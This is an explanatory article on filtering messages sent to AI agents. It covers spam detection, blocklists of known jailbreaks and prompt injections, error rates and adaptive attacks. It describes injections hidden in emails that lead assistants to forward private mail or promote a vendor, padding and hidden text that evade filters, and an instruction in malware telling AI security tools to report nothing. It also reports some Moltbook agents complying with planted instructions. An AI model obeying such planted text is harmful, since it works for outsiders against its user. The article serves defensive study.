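# How AI agents filter incoming messages: spam detection, blocking of known jailbreaks, and prioritisation

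## What reaches an agent and what a filter decides

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, changing a calendar or running code. Much of the text it works on comes from outside, including requests, emails, web pages, program output and posts by other agents. Message filtering checks that text before it reaches the agent. Some of the checks come from ordinary email, where providers have long sorted out junk. Others are newer and exist because language models follow written instructions, so text that an agent only reads can change what it does. A filter may compare each message with a blocklist of known bad messages or patterns. It may also use a learned classifier, a model that scores how likely the message is to be bad. A further step ranks the messages that pass so that the agent handles urgent ones first.

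### Where the messages come from

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes agents from chatbots by the loop they work in. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. Each pass through the loop can bring in new text. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) also includes memory in its definition of an agent. Through memory, a bad message can keep affecting an agent after the task that fetched it has ended.

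For example, a firm might give its staff an email assistant that can search a mailbox, open attachments and links, send mail and edit the calendar. The user types requests, such as to summarise the morning's unread mail. Anyone outside the firm who knows the address can send mail to the mailbox. Tools return the contents of web pages, shared documents and calendar entries. Other agents can also send messages. A supplier's scheduling assistant, for instance, might propose a delivery time.

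The technical channel a message arrives through is a poor guide to who wrote it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested Google's Gemini models as an assistant that fetched and sent mail through function calls, so a stranger's email arrived as a tool result. In the calendar version, the attacker shared an event with the user and put the attack in its text. The contest in Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* used a simulated mail client similar to the one in the Gemini tests. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an indirect prompt injection may work without any direct input from the user. Hossain and colleagues list forged messages and impersonation among the risks that traffic between agents adds.

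Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, the operator who builds the product, and the user. It should treat instructions inside an email the user shares as information about the email, and not simply obey them. Filters for hostile instructions are needed mainly because models do not follow this rule reliably. Shi and colleagues explain that current models distinguish imperfectly between the instructions and the data in their input.

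### Jailbreak, prompt injection, spam

A jailbreak is a message written to make a model break the rules set by its developer or operator. A prompt injection places instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Spam is unwanted messages sent in bulk, whether or not they carry an attack.

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish them by who the attacker and the target are. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to get content that is harmful to the public. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, and may expose the user's private data or delete their files. Shi and colleagues instead call any malicious input from the user a *direct* prompt injection, with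 jailbreaks as one type, and use *indirect* prompt injection only for instructions planted in retrieved data. Their indirect type matches the definition of prompt injection above.

| | Usual sender | Who bears the harm | What the sender wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The agent's own user | The public, and the operator whose rules the model breaks | Output or actions that the rules forbid |
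| Prompt injection | An outsider who can write into something the agent reads | The user | An agent that works for the outsider: leaked data, unauthorised mail, a favourable recommendation |
| Spam | A bulk sender | The recipients, in time and attention | Reach, and the few replies or sales that come with it |

These differences affect what a filter has to look for. A jailbreak is often recognisable by its subject, because the sender is requesting something the rules forbid. An injection may contain an instruction to forward a message to a certain address, which would be an ordinary request if it came from the user. Shi and colleagues point out that even a model that handles harmful content perfectly could follow such an instruction. A filter that looks only for dangerous or offensive subjects will miss it for the same reason.

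One email can belong to two of these kinds. Suppose a software vendor sends the same promotion to fifty thousand addresses and hides an instruction in it for AI assistants to rank the vendor's product above its rivals. The email is spam because of its volume and a prompt injection because of the hidden instruction. Google scanned a public archive of web pages for injections and found businesses making similar attempts to have AI assistants promote them, in one case with text that an automated marketing tool had apparently produced. Injections can also overlap with jailbreaks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injections they collected from the web.

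A filter that gives each message a single label can fail here. Moving the vendor's email to the junk folder solves the spam problem, but the assistant can still read the injection if it can search that folder.

### The possible decisions and their costs

A filter can admit a message to the agent, reject it, or defer it by leaving it in the queue for later. It can also quarantine the message, keeping it from the agent until a stronger check or a person has reviewed it, or stop and ask a person, usually the user, what to do.

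Deferral gives no protection, because a hostile email does the same damage when the agent reads it later. Rejection takes little effort and is final, but a rejection notice also shows the sender which wording failed. Nasr and colleagues used a detector's verdicts and confidence scores to guide an automated search for attacks that would pass it, and a bounced email gives an attacker a cruder form of that feedback. Asking a person helps only if the person sees what the agent would see. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. HTML email has similar hidden parts, so a reviewer needs to see the raw text.

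Wrongly admitting a message can do serious harm. Shi and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user asks for a summary of unread mail and the assistant forwards private messages to the attacker. Many attacks that get through still fail, though. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with injections from the web on 13 models, and the models complied in at most 8% of cases. That peak came from smaller models reading plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These injections were crude and untargeted, and a message written for one firm's assistant could succeed much more often.

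Blocking a legitimate message is a less noticeable error than letting a harmful one through, but a customer's order may go unanswered or a lawyer may miss a deadline. Anthropic states in its guidance that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, and the same applies to keeping an email from the agent.

A little arithmetic shows how to weigh the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a message is hostile, *L* the expected loss from admitting a hostile one, and *W* the loss from withholding a harmless one. Withholding is the better choice when

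*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, that is, when *p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

If a missed attack does fifty times as much harm as withholding a harmless message, the filter should withhold anything with more than about a 2% chance of being hostile. But the harm of withholding a harmless message depends on what happens to it. Quarantine delays the message, while rejection may lose it entirely. The filter should therefore have a low threshold (the score at which its decision changes) for quarantine and a much higher one for rejection.

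### Measuring the errors

Call a message flagged if the filter withholds it on suspicion. The usual measures are then:

- **Detection rate** (also called recall) = hostile messages flagged ÷ all hostile messages
- **False alarm rate** = harmless messages flagged ÷ all harmless messages
- **Precision** = hostile messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged
- **Base rate** = hostile messages ÷ all messages

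The detection rate and the false alarm rate describe the filter's performance on a given mix of attacks and harmless mail. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*,

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Suppose the firm's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are hostile, a base rate of 1%. A filter with a 90% detection rate catches 90 of them and misses 10. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so 15% of the 585 flagged messages are hostile. A person spending a minute on each flagged message would need almost ten hours to check them all.

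| False alarm rate | Hostile messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

So a false alarm rate that sounds small can still give reviewers more alerts than they can handle. Shi and colleagues set one of their filters to a 1% false alarm rate and described that rate as high. Moving from the table's top row to its bottom row requires a better filter, because raising the threshold on the same filter would normally also lose some of the 90 detections.

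Test collections tend to make filters look more precise than they are in use, because they contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assembles a corpus of 445,752 jailbreaks and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from dozens of sources, so 29% of it is attacks. On that mix, the filter with the 5% false alarm rate would reach a precision of 88%, compared with 15% in the firm's mailbox.

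The open web is at the other extreme. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 telltale phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, roughly eight in a million. At that base rate, even the filter in the table's bottom row would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every seven injections it caught. The phrase search was far more precise. Just under half of the 20,350 pages it matched held a real injection, because it wrongly matched only about nine harmless pages in a million. That precision may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers counted every match in a page's technical headers as genuine, and headers supplied 5,408 of the 12,075 injections they confirmed in this archive. The search also can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many injections used other words.

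Many of the false matches were texts about attacks, such as tutorials, documentation and news articles, which quote the phrases attackers use. Google also found that most hits in a naive scan were harmless, and many of those came from research papers and security blogs. In the firm's mailbox, the security team's newsletters would repeatedly set off the filter.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

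All of these rates assume that the hostile messages don't change. So does a test on a fixed set, in which someone collects attack messages once, runs them through the defence and counts the failures. An adaptive attacker sends a message, sees how the defence responds, then rewrites the message and tries again.

The gap between the two kinds of test can be enormous. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods fitted to it. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, attack success rose above 90%. (Attack success is not simply the reverse of the detection rate, since a message has to pass any filter and then also work on the model.)

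Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern within Google's Gemini models. A set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. When the researchers developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the strongest method succeeded in 53.6% of email cases and 94.6% of calendar cases. The two tests covered different tools, so adaptation may not explain the entire difference, but the researchers say the 18% alone would have misled them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a milder result: defences that did well on a fixed set of 420 attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive trials used only 40 cases, from a subset already known to be vulnerable, so the 50% can't be generalised to all attacks.

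The gap exists because an attacker looks for messages that the filter misses and can stop when he finds one. A detection rate on a fixed set is an average over messages that somebody happened to collect, often because they worked on older models, and the filter's makers may have trained it on similar ones. Willison concludes that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless as a security measure. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give an attacker even odds of getting through and 230 would give him a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from his failures will usually need fewer. However, in 8 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence that Shi and colleagues tried, the adaptive version did worse than attacks prepared without the defence in place, so a careful tester runs both.

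Suppose attackers reword the messages they send to the firm's mailbox until the filter with the 5% false alarm rate catches only 10% of them. The filter still flags 495 harmless emails a day, but it now catches only 10 hostile ones, and 90 attacks reach the assistant. The daily count of flags drops from 585 to 505, which someone monitoring it might well mistake for a drop in attacks.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. Willison's verdict fits a determined attacker who wants one person's data, but it is too harsh for opportunists, since Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop them. Most attackers on the web seem to be opportunists for now. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of the injections they found to 54 templates, and Google judged most of what it found to be unsophisticated, although its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February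 2026. But both studies began by searching for known phrases, so they would miss an attacker who had learned to avoid those phrases.

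## Detecting spam: senders, volume and content

A message can waste an agent's computation even if it contains no attack. A person deletes an unwanted promotion after a glance at the subject line, but an agent usually has to process the whole text to find out that it is worthless. Spam filters try to prevent this by checking the sender, the volume of similar messages, and the content.

### What spam costs an agent

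Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about four characters in English. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,497 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. The posts averaged 3,383 characters, or roughly 850 tokens, although some very long ones raise the average. If the firm's 10,000 daily messages are this long and 30% of them are spam, the spam comes to about 2.5 million tokens a day. Reading it once costs less than $8 at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens. But an agent sends its working text back to the model at every step of a task, so spam that stays in that text for twenty steps costs about $150 a day, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

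Spam also takes up space in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. A window of 200,000 tokens would hold about 235 posts of that average length. Cheong, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, found that a spammer published 4,999 Moltbook posts within one minute on January 31, 2026. An agent that fetched the hundred newest posts just afterwards would have received almost nothing but that spammer's posts.

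Third, junk can trigger actions. The same two accounts ran a second campaign of 1,884 posts, which contained instructions to upvote and follow. Cheong and colleagues did not measure whether any agents obeyed. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) classed 4.9% of the responses to attack posts on Moltbook as compliant and 7.5% as warnings or reports. A compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent carried out the instruction. Even spam without instructions can trigger a reply. An assistant told to answer every enquiry may respond to a bulk promotion, which confirms to the spammer that the address works.

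### Sender authentication and reputation

Email has three standards for checking where a message came from. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against the domain's published key. DMARC checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible "From" line, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

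These checks confirm which domain sent a message, but a spammer can own a domain. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026), from the email security vendor Barracuda, describes a phishing campaign that promised gift cards and expiring reward points. Barracuda detected more than a million of these emails between April and July. The attackers used hijacked legitimate websites or lookalike domains and had set up DKIM on them.

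A filter can also use the sender's reputation, such as how long the domain has been sending mail, how often recipients have reported it, and whether this recipient has ever written back. A first-time sender has no such history, but that is only weak evidence of spam because new customers are first-time senders too.

Reputation helps filter messages only if someone marks the bad ones as bad. Moltbook, like Reddit, has votes and karma, a running score for each account. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1,312,238 Moltbook posts and found that downvotes came to 0.6% of upvotes. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content together received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Karma was almost unrelated to activity, and the account with the most karma had written four posts. A filter that trusted well-rated accounts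 would have admitted much of the worst content on the site.

Reputation is also a weak signal where new identities are easy to create. Zhang and colleagues looked for four signs that accounts might share an operator: identical posts, names that differ only in a number, activity in the same ten-minute windows, and replies to oneself. They found at least one sign in 3,734 agents, 13.7% of the total, and the largest group of numbered names had 141 members. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms, because 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled only one agent each. That inference seems weak, since 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and one operator could have opened any number of them. But the 13.7% figure may be too high, because it includes agents that replied to their own posts, which doesn't show that their operators ran other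 accounts.

### Allowlists

An allowlist admits only senders the owner has approved. It depends on authentication, because otherwise anyone could write an approved address in the "From" line.

OpenClaw, the open-source framework through which agents typically join Moltbook, by default accepts direct messages only from senders on an allowlist. Its documentation as of early 2026 describes a procedure called pairing, in which a stranger who writes to the agent receives a short code and the agent does not process the message. If the owner approves the code, OpenClaw adds the sender to the allowlist. An owner who wants the agent to accept messages from anyone must change the settings. The documentation also warns that restricting who can message the agent does not stop prompt injections in the web pages, emails and attachments it reads.

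Pairing suits a personal assistant, but the firm's mailbox exists partly so that strangers can write to it, and holding every new customer's email for approval would defeat that purpose. For that mailbox, an allowlist is more useful for sparing known senders some of the spam checks. Their messages should still go through the injection checks, since an attacker may have taken over one of their accounts.

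### Rate limits and bursts

A rate limit caps how many messages a sender can submit in a given time. It requires no analysis of the text, and even a high limit would have stopped most of the January 31 flood. The two campaigns that day totalled 7,179 posts, or 3% of everything Cheong and colleagues collected over 17 days.

Moltbook changed its rules several times, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after each change. On February 8 the site limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Their average first-day activity fell from 32.9 actions to 4.0, almost entirely because they commented less. Posts per new agent fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, which is above the cap, so the site may not have enforced it on everyone. An earlier limit of 100 comments a day had no visible effect. None of these comparisons has a control group, and nearly three times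 as many agents joined in the period after the February 8 change as in the period before, so the two groups of new agents may have differed in other ways.

The February 14 rule against cryptocurrency promotion in the site's main forum shows how such comparisons can mislead. Daily crypto posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167, but crypto's share of the forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because total posting dropped by about 80%. The rule therefore explains little of the initial fall. Crypto's share was down to 15.1% in the week before February 25, when the site loosened its rules on following other agents and began to require agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became visible. Such a puzzle does little to stop spammers who use language models. Over the next week, crypto's share rose to 53.1%, and the number of posts that the site flagged as spam rose from about 1,000 a day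 to about 4,900.

A burst detector compares a sender's recent rate with a normal one, and normal rates differ between agents and people. Among the 100 most active agents still running near the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' study, 26% of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. A legitimate OpenClaw agent may also work in bursts, because a scheduler wakes it every 30 minutes by default to go through a list of tasks. Brach and colleagues counted 14,122 authors who exceeded ten posts an hour, about 40% of everyone who posted. Since most authors wrote fewer than ten posts in total, this count probably includes agents that posted two or three times in quick succession and then stopped. A burst detector should therefore require a minimum number of messages before calculating a rate.

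A spammer can stay under any limit per sender by using more senders. Zhang and colleagues found the same text, a command for creating units of a crypto token, posted 2,411 times under 136 names. On average, each name posted it about twice a day, which no reasonable rate limit would catch, so a filter has to compare the messages themselves.

### Finding near-duplicates

To detect exact copies, the filter can compute a hash of each message (a short fingerprint of its text) and count how often the same hash appears. However, changing a single character changes the hash, so a spammer can defeat this check by putting each recipient's name in the greeting.

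A filter can match messages despite small changes by comparing their shingles, which are runs of, for example, three consecutive words. "Claim your free reward points before Friday" contains five three-word shingles, from "claim your free" to "points before Friday". If the spammer replaces "Friday" with "Monday", four of the five stay the same. The two messages share four of their six distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 67%.

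Comparing every new message with every old one in this way would be slow. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find copies of web pages, shortens the work:

1. Apply a hash function to every shingle in the message, which turns each shingle into a number, and keep only the smallest number.
2. Repeat this with, say, 100 different hash functions. The 100 smallest numbers are the message's signature.
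3. Compare two signatures position by position. The share of positions that match is an estimate of the Jaccard similarity.

The estimate works because each hash function in effect picks one shingle at random from all those in the two messages. The messages' smallest numbers match if and only if both contain that shingle, and the probability of this is the Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions and a true similarity of 67%, the typical error is about 5 percentage points.

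The filter can avoid most comparisons by splitting each signature into 20 bands of five numbers and comparing only messages that agree on at least one full band. A pair with similarity *s* meets this condition with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰. The filter therefore compares almost all pairs that are 80% similar, but only about 5% of pairs that are 30% similar.

Near-duplicate detection shows that a message is one of many, but not that anyone objects to it. Invoices, calendar notices and newsletters the user subscribed to are near-duplicates too. Near-duplicate detection also fails if most of each message is new. Barracuda gives the example of a 20-word lure in a 400-word hidden story. If every copy has a freshly generated story, two copies share only the 18 shingles inside the lure, out of more than 800 across both, a similarity of about 2%.

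### Scoring words with naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is one of the oldest learned classifiers for spam, and it is simple enough to calculate by hand. Training it means counting how often each word appears in labelled spam and labelled legitimate mail. If "reward" appears in 4% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, its likelihood ratio is 4 / 0.2 = 20. A word that is half as common in spam as in legitimate mail, perhaps "meeting", has a ratio of 0.5.

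Suppose 30% of incoming mail is spam, and a message contains both words. The filter converts the 30% into odds, multiplies by the two ratios, and converts back:

- Odds before reading: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
- Odds after both words: 0.43 × 20 × 0.5 = 4.3
- Probability of spam: 4.3 / (1 + 4.3) = 81%

The method is "naive" because it multiplies the ratios as if each word were independent of the others, when related words tend to appear together. An email about a puppy is also likely to mention training and a leash, so those words add little information, but the filter counts each at full weight.

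### Padding with harmless words

Spammers can exploit this by adding innocent text. Suppose a spammer adds words that are slightly more common in legitimate mail, each with a ratio of 0.8. Each word has little effect alone, but the ratios multiply, so many such words together can have a large effect.

| Harmless words added | Probability of spam |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81% |
| 7 | 47% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 5% |

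A filter that quarantines everything above 50% would hold the original message but let through the version with seven extra words, even though both make the same offer.

Researchers measured this long before language models. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested padding against naive Bayes and one other statistical filter. A spammer with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. One who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed only 30. (An attacker who can slip messages into the filter's training data can change the ratios themselves.)

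In current campaigns, spammers usually hide the padding from people by making it tiny, matching it to the background colour, or moving it off the screen. The campaign Barracuda describes hid random stories and project notes full of words such as "puppy" and "notes", which offset "rewards" and "expires". Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* adds that spammers have used hidden text to confuse the language detection that some spam filters depend on.

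Spammers now often target AI filters. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott described two examples in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, both caught by their employer, the email security company Sublime Security. One was a fake cloud storage renewal with text from a real Adidas newsletter hidden inside it. The other imitated a health insurance announcement and contained a passage from a romance novel. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because the hidden text gives no instructions and only makes the message resemble legitimate mail.

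Whether padding works against AI filters is unclear. Bertiger and Wescott write that it depends on how rich the hidden text is and how weak the other signs of malice are. Wescott, who had seen a few dozen unique examples that week, told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", although he could imagine a case where it would. This is limited reassurance, because a security company mostly learns about the messages it catches. The same applies to Barracuda's million emails, and the company doesn't say how many got through. Spammers who keep using padding presumably think it helps.

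One defence is to count only the most telling words. If the filter used the five strongest in the example above, it would count three of the harmless words instead of ten, and the score would fall to 69% rather than 32%. The spammer would then have to find words with much lower ratios. A second defence is to use evidence that padding doesn't change. Sublime caught the Adidas example through signs including brand impersonation, suspicious links and a first-time sender. If a suspicious link had a ratio of 10 and a first-time sender a ratio of 3, they would raise the padded message's score from 32% back up to 93%.

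A third defence is to score only the text that a person would see, as Barracuda recommends. Without the hidden words, the score returns to 81%, and copies of the same lure become near-duplicates again. This isn't enough to protect an agent that reads the raw email, because the agent still processes 400 words of fiction and the filter hasn't checked them for injections. So the filter should either remove hidden text before the agent reads the message or scan it separately for injections. Hidden text is only a weak reason for suspicion, since many legitimate newsletters hide a line of preview text.

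### Measurements of spam on Moltbook

Moltbook provides the largest public record of what agents receive when almost anyone can post. At least four groups have measured its unwanted content, with very different results.

| Study | Sample | How it identified the content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over 9 days | Identical text | 51% of comments and about 21% of posts were duplicates |
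| Brach and colleagues | 232,497 posts and 2.2 million comments over 12 days | A rule for repeated words and phrases | 46 of 2.66 million text fields |
| Brach and colleagues | The same posts | Identical embeddings | About 16% of posts |
| Cheong and colleagues | 228,684 posts over 17 days | A language model with written categories | 12.9% of posts manipulative, 1.5% malicious |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days | A spam flag in the platform's data | 10.0% of posts, 1.1% of comments |
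| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 of those posts and 2.1 million comments | Similarity to hand-labelled posts | 1.6% spam, 16.9% promotion, 17.3% manipulative |

Much of the variation comes from the definition of spam. Brach and colleagues' rule checks for repetition within a single text, so it misses a normal-looking post that an agent publishes a thousand times. They found those copies with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. Identical embeddings suggested that the posts came from templates.

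The platform's flag appears to have missed most of the obvious spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 64.1% of the 831,889 posts in the main forum were automated commands for creating crypto tokens. These commands, about 533,000 in total, made up 41% of all posts on the site. The platform flagged only 131,657 posts of any kind, so it caught at most a quarter of the commands. A near-duplicate check would probably have caught far more, since the commands follow a fixed format.

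Promotional and manipulative content is harder to count. Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 posts that two experts had labelled. They grouped the embeddings of the labelled posts in each category into 20 clusters, then assigned each remaining post and comment to the category of the nearest cluster. Their promotion category includes ordinary project announcements and software releases, so the 16.9% figure doesn't measure unwanted advertising. Cheong and colleagues had a language model sort the posts, and experts checked about 400 by hand. The experts disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that this category may include too much.

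The two studies define their harm categories in almost the same words, yet Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 7.2% of items as malicious and Cheong and colleagues only 1.5%. Their samples differ, because most items in the first study were comments and the second covered only posts. The 1.5% is probably more precise, since a security expert reviewed the posts that the model had marked as malicious, though the expert could not find any that the model had missed.

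All four studies cover the site's first days, so they are not independent confirmations. People could also post through agent accounts, so it is unclear how many of the posts came from agents. This makes no difference to the firm's filter, because a junk post uses the same amount of the assistant's resources whoever wrote it.

### Language models compared with older filters

A language model with a written spam policy can judge a message by its meaning, so it can recognise a promotion even if none of the words have appeared in earlier spam. It can also give reasons. Sublime's AI analyst flagged the health insurance email and noted that the email used irrelevant stories to evade spam filters, an idea that Naive Bayes cannot represent.

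There is some evidence that this improves accuracy. *Spam-T5* (Labonne and Moran, 2023) compared language models with naive Bayes and other older classifiers on four public collections of messages. The language models did better in most cases, especially when there were few labelled examples to learn from. But the collections were old, and the models were trained for the task and small by current standards. The 2026 reports from Sublime and Barracuda do not show whether current models are more accurate than older classifiers. Sublime describes two emails it caught and Barracuda counts the emails it detected, but neither gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, and neither ran an older classifier on the same mail.

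The difference in cost is much clearer. Naive Bayes looks up each word and multiplies some numbers, which costs practically nothing. A language model has to read the message, which is the expense the filter is meant to avoid. For the firm's 10,000 daily messages, a filter model at $3 per million tokens would cost about $25 a day. If the assistant would have read each of the 3,000 spam messages only once, blocking them saves less than $8. A filter model at a tenth of the price costs about $2.50, which is less than it saves. The expensive model is worth using if the spam would have stayed in the assistant's context for many steps, or if the filter also prevents harmful actions.

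Both kinds of filter need maintenance as spam changes. The word ratios in naive Bayes go out of date, and updating them takes newly labelled mail. With a language model, the operator can often add a sentence to the policy instead. But Barracuda warns that language models often process an email's source code without knowing which parts the recipient can see, unless trained or instructed to ignore hidden text. They may also follow instructions in the messages they are checking. IT Brew reports that in June 2025 Check Point Research, a security company's research group, described malware containing an instruction for AI security tools to report that they had found nothing. Spammers use language models too, and Barracuda points out that they can now generate endless filler for free, so that every email in a campaign is different.

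Companies are adopting AI filters anyway. According to IT Brew, a 2026 report by the security company Mimecast found that 55% of the organisations it surveyed used AI to detect and monitor threats, up from 46% a year earlier. Wescott, whose company sells such a filter, advises treating it as one of several layers of defence.

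## Blocking known jailbreaks with lists of past attacks

Blocklists are useful because many attackers reuse other people's text, like the 54 templates behind most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. The near-duplicate checks for spam compare incoming messages with one another, so they need several copies to detect a match. A blocklist can stop the first copy that reaches the firm if someone has already seen the attack elsewhere and recorded it. Many lists hold both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are matched in the same way.

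### Where entries come from

Public collections are the easiest source of past attacks. Hong and colleagues drew their jailbreaks from 48 of them. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) took test prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and research papers. Such material needs cleaning before anyone uses it to block messages. *Curated prompt injection attack database for defensive AI security research*, a Python package on PyPI, kept only about 1,300 of more than 3,900 collected prompts after a quality check.

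Contests can produce large collections of attacks. HackAPrompt alone produced more than 600,000 prompts, according to the security wiki OffSecML. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) published 461,640 emails that contestants had sent to a simulated mail assistant. For each email, they recorded whether the assistant retrieved it, whether the defence flagged it, and whether the assistant then sent the mail that the attacker wanted. An operator can use these records to list only the attacks that succeeded.

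Without such a selection, a contest archive makes a poor blocklist. Some contestants sent emails just to see how the defences reacted. A language model that labelled the first phase's submissions found no injection in 9,452 of them and was unsure about another 23,911. The attacks also shared the narrow goal of making the assistant write to a particular address. A real attacker would use a different address and probably have a different goal.

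Incident reports can also supply entries. One report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists likely prompts behind a political influence operation and an attack on internet-connected cameras, along with rules to detect them. These prompts are reconstructions, so they may differ from what the attackers typed. Some also resemble ordinary requests. One asks for a casually worded comment supporting a political position, which a campaign volunteer might well request too. The firm's own incidents make better entries because its logs contain the actual message.

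Firms can also subscribe to a shared feed. The security researcher Thomas Roccia developed PromptIntel, a platform that collects hostile prompts and offers them to other software. The security software company Filigran provides a connector that imports these prompts using STIX, a standard format for describing threats. The standards body OASIS (2021) publishes STIX together with TAXII, a protocol for exchanging the descriptions. The drawback of a public feed is that attackers can also read it and check their own text against it before they send anything.

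### What an entry should record

In *When Prompts Become Indicators*, the threat-intelligence software company dogesec recommends keeping the observed text separate from any judgement about it. The text is a fact, but its category and the analyst's confidence may change, and the same text can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. For example, a request for code that opens a network connection matters much more for a coding agent with access to a server than for an assistant that can only read and send mail.

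Each PromptIntel record holds a prompt with its author, date, severity, threat type and the model it was used on, and often a detection rule. These extra fields can be unreliable. In one record that dogesec reproduces in a follow-up article, the severity is medium, but the detection rule lists it as high. dogesec's conversion to STIX also copies the users' average rating into the confidence field. Nobody had rated this prompt, so its confidence would be zero, and a filter that skipped low-confidence entries would ignore it.

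For the firm's mailbox, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Original text | The full injection, stored where the assistant cannot read it |
| Fingerprints | Hash of the normalised text; embedding, with the name of the model that produced it |
| Origin | The firm's own mailbox, 3 March, recorded by an analyst |
| Goal | Forward invoices to an outside address |
| Test result | Worked on the assistant's current model in 4 of 10 trials |
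| Threshold | 0.22 |
| Last match | 19 May |
| Review date | 3 September |

The operator needs the original text to recalculate the embedding after changing embedding models. Two models give the same text unrelated lists of numbers, so old embeddings can't be compared with new ones. The origin helps recipients decide whether to trust an entry. OASIS's *STIX Best Practices Guide Version 1.0.0* (2022) advises producers to name the creator of every entry, or to use a consistent pseudonym if the creator wants to stay anonymous, so that recipients can still judge how reliable that source has been.

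### Exact and normalised matches

Methods of comparing a message with the list differ mainly in how much an attack can change and still match. Suppose the firm's list holds the invoice injection from the table above. The next table shows how the methods would handle six later messages, with rules and embeddings run on the normalised text.

| Incoming message | Exact hash | Hash after normalisation | Rule | Embedding |
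|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| The same words with odd spacing and invisible characters | No | Match | Match | Match |
| A paraphrase | No | No | Only if it keeps the key phrase | Usually |
| A translation into Japanese | No | No | No | Depends on the model |
| The attack inside a long newsletter | No | No | Match | Depends on the share of the text |
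| A security bulletin that quotes the attack | No | No | Match | Depends on the share of the text |

Exact matching requires storing only a hash of each known attack. At 32 bytes each, hashes of all 445,752 jailbreaks in Hong and colleagues' collection would take up about 14 megabytes, and looking one up takes a tiny fraction of a second. False alarms are very rare, and happen when someone has put a harmless text on the list by mistake or when an employee reports an attack by pasting it into an otherwise empty email.

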